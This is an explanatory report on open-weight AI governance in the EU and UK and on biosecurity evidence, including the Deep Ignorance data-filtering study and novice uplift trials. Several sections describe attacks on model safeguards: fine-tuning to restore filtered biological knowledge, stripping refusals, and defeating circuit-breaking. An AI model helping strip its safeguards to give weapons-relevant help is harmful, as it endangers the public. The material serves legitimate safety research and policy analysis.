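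Lawmakers amended the Act shortly before these powers began. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but left unchanged the open-source exemption and the duties for models with systemic risk. It also removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU, on the grounds that these codes have "limited legal effect". Providers that don't sign the Code can expect more requests for information and model access.

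The rules also apply to foreign companies, and uploading weights to a public repository counts as putting a model on the EU market. A Chinese developer that publishes a large enough model therefore has the same duties as a European one, although the Commission may find it harder to collect a fine from a company with no business in the EU.

Timing is a bigger difficulty for open weights. Under the Code, a company must give the Commission's AI Office its full risk report by the time it releases the model, though the Office can agree to accept an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. No official has to approve the release. If the Office then finds a serious biological risk in the report, it could ask the company to restrict access to a closed model, but people may already have downloaded the weights of an open one. Providers give notice much earlier, before training,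 but there is no finished model to test at that stage.

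## How UK bodies assessed open weights, and the safeguard research they took part in

The EU wrote rules for open models into law, but in 2024 the British government decided not to legislate yet. It thought open release was good for science but might be unsafe for the most powerful models, and it wanted more evidence. Its AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, was responsible for gathering some of that evidence. Researchers there have since helped test a way to keep knowledge about biological weapons out of open-weight models.

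### Papers for the 2023 summit

In October 2023, just before hosting an international AI Safety Summit, the UK government published three papers on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best at the time. The papers were not statements of government policy.

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* gives the strongest endorsement of open weights for research. It notes that people could cheaply remove an open model's safety features, but calls open release "essential" for innovation and for broader research into AI safety and "AI for good". A footnote supports the claim about safety features, but none supports the claim about research. The passage compares open release only with API access, not with lending the weights to researchers.

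The government also saw risks in APIs. People can train a new model on a closed model's answers, as happened with Alpaca, which was trained on answers from GPT-3.5 but lacked GPT-3.5's safety features. An API may also take less skill and money to use than downloaded weights, which could make misuse easier.

On biological weapons, the UK government wrote that models could already give instructions for laboratory work and help troubleshoot experiments. It considered that models then had a limited effect on biological and chemical risk but expected the effect to grow, and reported that experts disagreed about how much. It also noted that no study had yet tested whether a model offered any help beyond web search. RAND and OpenAI published experiments making that comparison a few months later.

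Specialised biological tools were mostly outside the paper's scope. The government still warned that they are often open source, which makes safeguards hard to apply, and that general-purpose models could make the tools easier to use.

The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The office wrote that open systems let a larger community look for biases, risks and faults. If everyone relied on a few closed models, an undetected fault could spread to everything built on them. But the office also wrote that open models are available to more malicious users and that a regulator would have far more people to deal with.

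The Office also said that even running or fine-tuning an open-source model took more computing power than an average academic group had. This limits the research benefit of publishing weights.

The paper includes five scenarios for 2030. In one, open-source developers combine several AI systems into highly capable agents, and intelligence services begin to notice terrorist groups trying to use them to develop biological weapons. Academics in the same scenario use new AI tools to make a series of rapid discoveries. The Office stressed that its scenarios were not predictions, and it deliberately left out benign ones, so this scenario doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

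The third paper, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), lists practices that AI companies might adopt. One is to remove training data likely to give a model dangerous capabilities, an idea the institute's researchers later helped test. Another is to decide in advance on risk thresholds and what to do if a model reaches them. The government also suggested that companies consider a model's potential benefits when they assess its risks, a step the EU's Code of Practice later left optional. The government said that choosing between an API and open release needs significant care, but did not recommend either.

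### Parliament's advice and the government's reply

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The committee credited open models with wider access and more competition, but worried that dangerous capabilities could spread beyond anyone's control. It said closed models offered more control but could concentrate power. The committee asked the government to review the security implications quickly and to make sure that any new rules supported competition.

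The committee considered a catastrophe unlikely within three years but could not rule one out. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage. It was troubled by the lack of agreed warning indicators, a gap the NTIA tried to fill with its monitoring plan five months later. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, because it thought relying on a few companies' voluntary commitments would be "naïve".

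None of its ten main recommendations mentions biological weapons or lists research as a benefit of open models. Its chair, Tina Stowell, later urged the government in a speech to avoid policies that limit open-source AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*. She discussed academic research mainly as part of a strategy for commercial opportunities and university spin-outs.

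The UK government set out its own position the same month in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to a consultation. It wrote that open release had "overall, been beneficial for innovation, transparency, and accountability", as quoted in Steptoe's *UK articulates pro-innovation approach to AI*. It also saw an emerging consensus that developers should explore testing the most powerful models before release, including models they might release openly. The test results could affect which forms of release were available to a developer, according to Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*.

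Donelan (2024), the science and technology secretary, replied to the Lords committee in April, repeating the government's statement that openness is "critical to scientific progress". She promised that any policy on highly capable models would try to avoid harming valuable open-source work. She wrote that the developers of the most powerful systems might need binding rules, but that the government would not rush to legislate before it fully understood the risks and possible remedies. The NTIA reached a similar conclusion in July.

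Donelan's answer on open models refers to "potentially dangerous capabilities" without naming biology. "Scientific progress" is just as broad and could include interpretability, testing, safeguards and vaccine design, but she gives no example of any that needed open weights. Elsewhere in the reply, she lists £300 million already invested in computing for researchers and businesses, and plans for another £500 million. That money addresses the Government Office for Science's concern about computing power, whereas publishing weights does not.

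### What the AI Security Institute recommends

By 2025 the UK AI Security Institute was working on how developers could reduce the risks of publishing weights. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* called open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and credited them with greater transparency, more people looking for flaws and less market concentration. It also warned that harmful capabilities can spread quickly and irreversibly, and that users can remove safeguards at little cost.

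The post describes a range of measures, with ratings that reflect the best guesses of the institute's safeguards team. The team considered two especially important:

- **Training data curation**, which means removing harmful material before training so that the model never learns it.
- **Full-access audits**, in which testers with the model's weights fine-tune it for harmful purposes and measure the worst it can do.

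The need for full-access audits strongly supports giving outside auditors a model's weights but only weakly supports publishing them, because an audit is supposed to inform the decision to release the model and so has to happen before the public has the weights.

The team thought less of some other measures. People can undo existing kinds of tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with a few dozen training examples. They can also switch off a content filter that comes with an open model, although the filter may still prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users. A developer that regrets a release can halt downloads and offer a safer replacement, which slows the old model's spread.

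The UK AI Security Institute also listed keeping a high-risk model's weights private as a strong defence, but did not say how much risk would justify doing so. The post gives biological threats as an example of what a developer might filter out and does not estimate how much an open-weight model would help an attacker.

*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. This shows how common the practice is, but not that anyone has used such a model for biology.

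The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on open models. In 2026 the institute estimated that these models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Some of its researchers also worked with academics on a list of unsolved problems. *Open technical problems in open-weight AI model risk management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, describes much the same benefits and risks as the institute's post.

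### Training models without the dangerous text

The institute's confidence in data curation rests partly on an experiment by its own staff, reported in *Deep Ignorance*. The paper has ten authors, seven of whom list the institute as an affiliation. The other three are from EleutherAI, including Stella Biderman, who had the original idea.

Fine-tuning can undo safeguards added to a finished model, so the team wanted to know whether a model trained without the dangerous material would be harder to fine-tune for misuse.

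The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. One model trained on unfiltered text, while the others trained on the same kind of text after a filter had removed documents related to biological threats.

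The filter had up to two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The team had built the list by running Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, which the team had trained on documents labelled by experts and by other models, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

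The strongest version skipped the filter's second stage and removed every document that the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first part of training and 9.36% in the second. A weaker version used both stages for the second part of training, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. Running the two-stage filter took less than 1% as much computation as training a model.

For comparison, the team applied circuit-breaking, one of the best existing safeguards, to the unfiltered model. Circuit-breaking trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text and keep them nearly unchanged on harmless text. In a second version, the team also disturbed the model's activations during training to prepare it for attacks that do the same.

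### Measuring what the models had learned

The team measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test by Li and colleagues. They found the test flawed because someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

To get round this, they used two smaller sets of questions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which had 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. This set was harder to answer using shortcuts.

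On the first set, the filtered models showed less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered model, but slightly more than models with circuit-breaking. On the second, they scored about the same as random guessing. Neither safeguard did much damage to the models' general abilities, which the team tested with exam questions, common-sense problems and reading tasks.

The team's tests of general abilities covered high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. The tests therefore don't measure how useful the filtered model is for defensive biology. A filter that removes any document with two suspicious terms probably removes a good deal of ordinary virology, much as unlearning did, so a vaccine researcher could find the filtered model much less useful.

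### Trying to put the knowledge back

The team then attacked the models as someone with downloaded weights could. They fine-tuned each one on the 24,453 hazardous documents for about 10,000 updates of the weights, which took two passes through the documents, or about 305 million tokens. The team repeated the attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training a small add-on, which needs less computation.

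The filtered models resisted for the whole run. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, so the team reported a more than tenfold improvement.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model. Circuit-breaking soon stopped working, even though the text had nothing to do with biology. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This may be the more useful result for honest developers, who would often remove a safeguard like circuit-breaking by accident.

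| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit-breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | Holds for about 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Hazardous text supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning plus hazardous text in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Resisting a 10,000-step attack is impressive compared with earlier results but modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and the team acknowledged that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

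The team thought an attacker would find the data harder to get than the computing power. Li and colleagues had spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, and the team suggested that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and help from experts. This estimate is uncertain because the $200,000 also paid for writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, while dangerous data could be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless material in WMDP. If data is the main obstacle, controls on the most dangerous biological datasets would make filtered models safer.

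The team also tried training models on false biology, using hazardous documents that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, had rewritten with errors. Mixing these into the training data did not clearly improve on filtering, and further training on them often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspected that the text had familiarised the models with biological language and helped them guess.

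### Supplying the text in the prompt

A model doesn't have to remember a fact if a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool finds it. The team tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each model answered every question once without help and once with the relevant abstract provided.

When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Filtering had removed facts about biological threats but had not stopped the models from using such facts when the prompt supplied them. Circuit-breaking did stop this. A model with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one, but no combination withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the text in the prompt, and someone with the weights can do both.

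The team pointed out that a person who can search for a document can also read it, so the model may add little in such cases. That is reasonable for a simple fact but less convincing for a long technical paper that a novice could not follow without help. The questions do not test that kind of help, because the abstracts made them trivial for non-experts.

For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. The team suggested that a provider could train a model without hazardous biology, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the two only for users it trusts. A vaccine laboratory could then use the model with the database, while the public used the model alone. The developer of an open-weight model cannot limit this capability to trusted users after releasing the weights, because any user can give the model whatever documents they have.

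The experiment has other limits. The models were small, handled only text and had not been trained to follow instructions. The team stopped at a model size and training length at which the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the full WMDP biology test, not far above the score from always picking the longest answer. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remained in its training data. No one tested whether the models could help a person make a weapon.

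The result may not carry over to other kinds of harm either. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that their models sometimes became easier to attack. The team tested some of those models and found that filtering did not consistently protect them. The team suspected that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

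### Whether the experiment needed open weights

*Deep Ignorance* is the best example so far of open-model research aimed at preventing biological misuse. The team trained its own model for the main experiment instead of using one published by another developer, so the paper does not prove that such research needs open weights. A company donated processors for building the filters, and the tampering tests ran on Isambard, a British academic computing cluster.

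Published weights helped with parts of the work. The team used Llama to build the blocklist, though a closed model could probably have done that through an API, just as Claude wrote the test questions. Having the weights was more important for the small model in the filter's second stage, because the team needed to adapt it. The team also needed the weights of the other group's models to attack their safeguard with fine-tuning. Being able to check another group's safeguard this way is a real research benefit of openness.

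The team then published its own models. Others can now try to break the filtering, compare the inner workings of models trained with and without the hazardous text, or test unlearning methods. Publishing the models posed little risk because they are weaker than other open models of their size. As a further precaution, the team did not publish the documents it had filtered out.

The experiment supports publishing weights for safeguard research, but mainly the weights of small models built for the purpose. It gives much less support to publishing the most capable models. Researchers need to know whether filtering still works at that scale, and the team called for tests on larger models, but a developer could run those tests itself or share a filtered model privately with outsiders who want to attack it.

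Outsiders would also need to know what the developer had removed. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful material, but the team found that none had said precisely what they filtered, how they did it, or how well it worked. Publishing the weights would not provide those details.

None of this work is defensive biology. If filtering also makes a model worse at virology, developers who use it to make open release safer will release models that are less useful to defenders.

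### An international panel's view

The *International AI Safety Report* presents the views of an international panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and is not UK policy. The panel's case for open weights is partly about cost. In the January 2025 edition, quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, it wrote that open weights give researchers worldwide direct access to a component that is "prohibitively expensive for most actors to develop independently". Researchers can use this access to fix a model's flaws as well as to extend its abilities.

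The argument about cost is sound for research on large models. A university that wants to study how a leading model behaves after fine-tuning has to get the weights from someone else. The filtering team could avoid this problem because small, weak models were enough to answer its question.

In a November 2025 update, the panel reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. The weakness of these safeguards narrows the safety gap between open and closed models, though a closed model's provider may notice the failed attempts and block the account.

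Developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this as a way to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. A developer that publishes its weights keeps control only of the safeguards applied in training, so the safety of an open-weight model depends heavily on whether filtering the training data works.

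Some of the same people were involved in the panel's and the institute's work, so the agreement between the two is not fully independent support. Stephen Casper led the attacks in the filtering experiment and contributed to the panel's January 2025 report. He and Bengio also helped write the list of unsolved problems.

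## Whether the biological premises of the 2024 reviews still hold

The case for waiting in 2024 depended on two beliefs. The first was that language models gave an attacker no measurable help beyond what the internet already offered. The second was that open-weight models trailed closed ones by long enough for a government to see a danger coming and react. Researchers have since tested the first belief in a laboratory. They have also measured the gap between open and closed models several times, but mostly with tests that have little to do with biology.

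### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The RAND and OpenAI experiments of 2023 and 2024 compared people's written work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to teach themselves the skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use.

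The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use only the internet. Staff taught everyone safety and the basics of using a language model, but no laboratory techniques. The people who judged the samples did not know who had used a model. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, so the trial is a better guide to misuse of an unprotected model than RAND's experiment, in which refusals hindered participants.

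The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three.

Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with only the internet is 6.6%, the result is compatible with models lowering it to under 2% or raising it to about 17%.

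*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of experts and experienced forecasters conducted before the trial. The respondents, who included 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. They badly overestimated how many novices would finish. But they expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which lies within the trial's interval, so the trial did not refute the relative benefit they had predicted.

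Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks, which included measuring small volumes of liquid and RNA. They estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. A larger share of the people with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

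The models seem to have helped modestly, possibly not at all, and probably did not produce a threefold gain on the average task. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them have both improved since. The trial was also easier than real life in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy materials, and practised separate tasks instead of carrying out one project from start to finish.

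### The same generation of models on written problems

Models from the same period greatly helped novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

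Zhang and colleagues had expert results for four of the test sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices. Models alone often did better than novices using them. On one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026).

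Other tests of knowledge gave similar results. The UK AI Security Institute found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) found that many biology tests no longer distinguish between leading models. Recent gains were mostly in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk.

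By mid-2025, it was wrong to believe that models were no more help than the internet on written problems. That doesn't settle whether they help in the laboratory, where a novice also has to judge whether an answer is right and then carry it out.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that published instructions have existed for decades and that the hard part of biology is the physical work. Even learning to move small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts, usually with help from someone experienced. If a lack of hands-on skill is what stops attackers, a better chatbot helps them little for now.

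Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, take the opposite view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives some support to each side. In the internet-only group, 55% learned to grow cells to the required standard, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected for a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. But very few people in either group completed the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone work, as their most helpful resource.

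A later study of the trial's records suggests that the models were partly responsible for the lack of uplift among novices. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND examined participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks. They focused on choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, a step that people could do entirely at a computer.

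Hong and colleagues had counted 56 model users as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) went on to assemble the DNA. Many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, so the 21% partly reflects wrong choices, though it makes laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and the success rate measured against those 29 was 41%.

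That figure probably overstates how well everyone else would have done with correct advice. People who spotted the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway. But a better model could remove errors of this kind even if users' manual skills stayed the same. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and answered poorly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

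Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial using 2026 models by the start of December 2026. Such trials are slow. The results of the 2025 trial came out six months after the last laboratory session, and by then developers had already released stronger models.

### How a trial and a precautionary rating can both be right

While the trial was under way, OpenAI began rating its products "High" for biological and chemical risk, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It gave this rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, in July 2025 and to GPT-5 in August. In both cases, OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help and was taking a precaution. Participants received GPT-5 on its release and used it for the last two weeks of the trial.

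Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In 2026 it gave that rating to all three of its GPT-5.6 models.

Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons in its own trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies of this kind had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates did better on written virology and attack-planning tasks with AI than with the internet alone, although even their best plans were not fully workable. The laboratory trial excluded skilled people like these.

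The trial and the ratings are consistent. Hong and colleagues found that models had not clearly helped the average novice, whereas OpenAI asked whether it could rule out serious help. The trial would not have let it do so, because the interval for a typical task extends to a 2.6-fold improvement and an average can hide a few people who benefit much more. A company can reasonably take precautions against an effect of that size before anyone has shown that it exists.

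How much precaution is reasonable also depends on the harm it does when it proves unnecessary. If OpenAI overestimates the risk of a closed model, some biologists lose time to needless refusals until the company relaxes its safeguards. A developer with the same doubts about an open-weight model might have to keep the weights private, which would also deprive safety researchers who wanted them. But if the developer released the weights and the model proved dangerous, it could not undo the release.

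So a High rating for a closed model is useful mainly as a signal to start testing. It is not, by itself, a reason to restrict an open model of similar ability, and it would not meet the NTIA's condition for a restriction, since OpenAI said in its first ratings that it lacked definitive evidence of the harm.

Later models have not improved evenly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which two pandemic science experts tried to get ideas for new biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. They found the model weak at combining known concepts into something new. OpenAI also had an outside company test how much of a multi-week laboratory project the model could run in simulation, but said it had not yet decided what result would be worrying. The NTIA faced the same difficulty in 2024, when it wanted thresholds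 for risks that nobody knew how to measure.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The second belief was about how far behind open-weight models were. MIRI told the NTIA in 2024 that the lag was roughly two years, and other estimates in the inquiry reportedly ranged from about 6 to 18 months. Recent measurements of the lag are mostly shorter.

| Who measured it | What the tests covered | Gap |
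|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, models from January to September 2025 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 estimate, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January.

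The figures from the UK institute (AISI) come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on short cyber tasks and a closed model from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. AISI considered the comparison on long attacks weaker because it used fewer tests.

These figures show no steady trend. Epoch's estimate rose by a month, while the UK institute's fell by two or three months. The UK institute warned that its result does not predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026. In July, Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 on cyberattacks, The Decoder reported. Still, all the recent estimates are well below two years, and only the longest would have given the NTIA time for another nine-month inquiry.

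### From a closed model's rating to a date for open models

Suppose an official had treated OpenAI's rating of GPT-5 as a warning and wanted to know when an open-weight model would be equally capable. With Epoch's later figures, the reasoning would go like this:

1. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and rated it High in biology as a precaution.
2. Adding the average gap of four months gives early December 2025.
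3. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released on 1 December, scores 146.5.
4. Kimi K2.6 appears to be the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5, with a score of 151.6. Moonshot AI released it on 20 April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5.

The average gave a date more than four months too early. But the scores are imprecise, and GPT-5's could plausibly be as low as 146.4, so DeepSeek-V3.2 may already have matched it. An official could therefore have defended any date from December to April.

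Even an exact date would apply only to general ability. None of this shows that Kimi K2.6 can help a novice with biology as much as GPT-5 can.

Developers can make a model's biological knowledge better or worse without changing much else, as the filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance* showed. An open-weight model trained on filtered text could stay far behind closed models in hazardous biology while matching them in other subjects. Open models could also lag less in biology than in other subjects, because users can train them on specialist papers after release, as BioMistral's developers did.

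The gap also varies between skills that seem closely related. For the same model, the UK's AISI measured a gap of four months on one kind of cyber test and nearly seven on another. Biology has less in common with either kind of test than they have with each other, and AISI states that its cyber results do not support inferences about other capabilities.

OpenAI rated GPT-5 High because it could not rule out a danger, so the rating does not set a measured level of biological ability for open models to reach. Users also cannot download GPT-5 and remove its safeguards. An open-weight model with its refusals removed might give an attacker more help than GPT-5 with its safeguards, so the risk from open models could come before they match GPT-5's knowledge of biology.

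To measure the gap between open and closed models in biology, evaluators would have to give both the same tests, with safeguards removed, and repeat them as new models come out. They could follow the UK institute's cyber comparison. To measure laboratory uplift, they would also need a trial with an open-weight model, because participants in the 2025 trial used only closed ones.

### Biological tests of open models and design tools

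OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company tested what a determined attacker might achieve by training the model further to be as capable as possible in biology. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. It might have added slightly to what people could already do with other open-weight models.

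Wallace and colleagues compared the new weights both with a closed model and with weights already public, which is close to what the NTIA meant by marginal risk. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The test also doesn't provide much evidence about today's open models, since the larger version of gpt-oss scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, about 11 points below the open model Kimi K2.6.

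Neither the trial nor the gap helps much in assessing biological design tools, because their users are mostly trained scientists and some of the leading tools have open weights from the start.

Since the 2024 reviews, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used the AI models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs infected and killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026).

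Phages do not infect people, and doctors may be able to use them against bacteria that resist antibiotics. The experiment shows that an open design tool can contribute to potentially useful medicine. It also weakens the argument that these tools only produce suggestions on a screen, though it does not show that they could design a virus dangerous to humans.

The main safeguard on Evo 2, as on the first Evo, is the exclusion of certain viruses from its training data. Black and colleagues tested this safeguard in 2025 and found it only partly effective, because others could restore some of the missing ability after release. The restored ability, measured by how well the model predicted features of viruses, was limited. They did not test whether anyone could use it to design a working pathogen. The result supports the concern that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raised about Evo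 in 2024.

Governments have also begun to support defensive biology by means other than open weights. In autumn 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its researchers are to use AI to study disease and find medicines and vaccines, and to work on preventing misuse. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access, a form of structured access, to its leading Gemini models and specialised science models.
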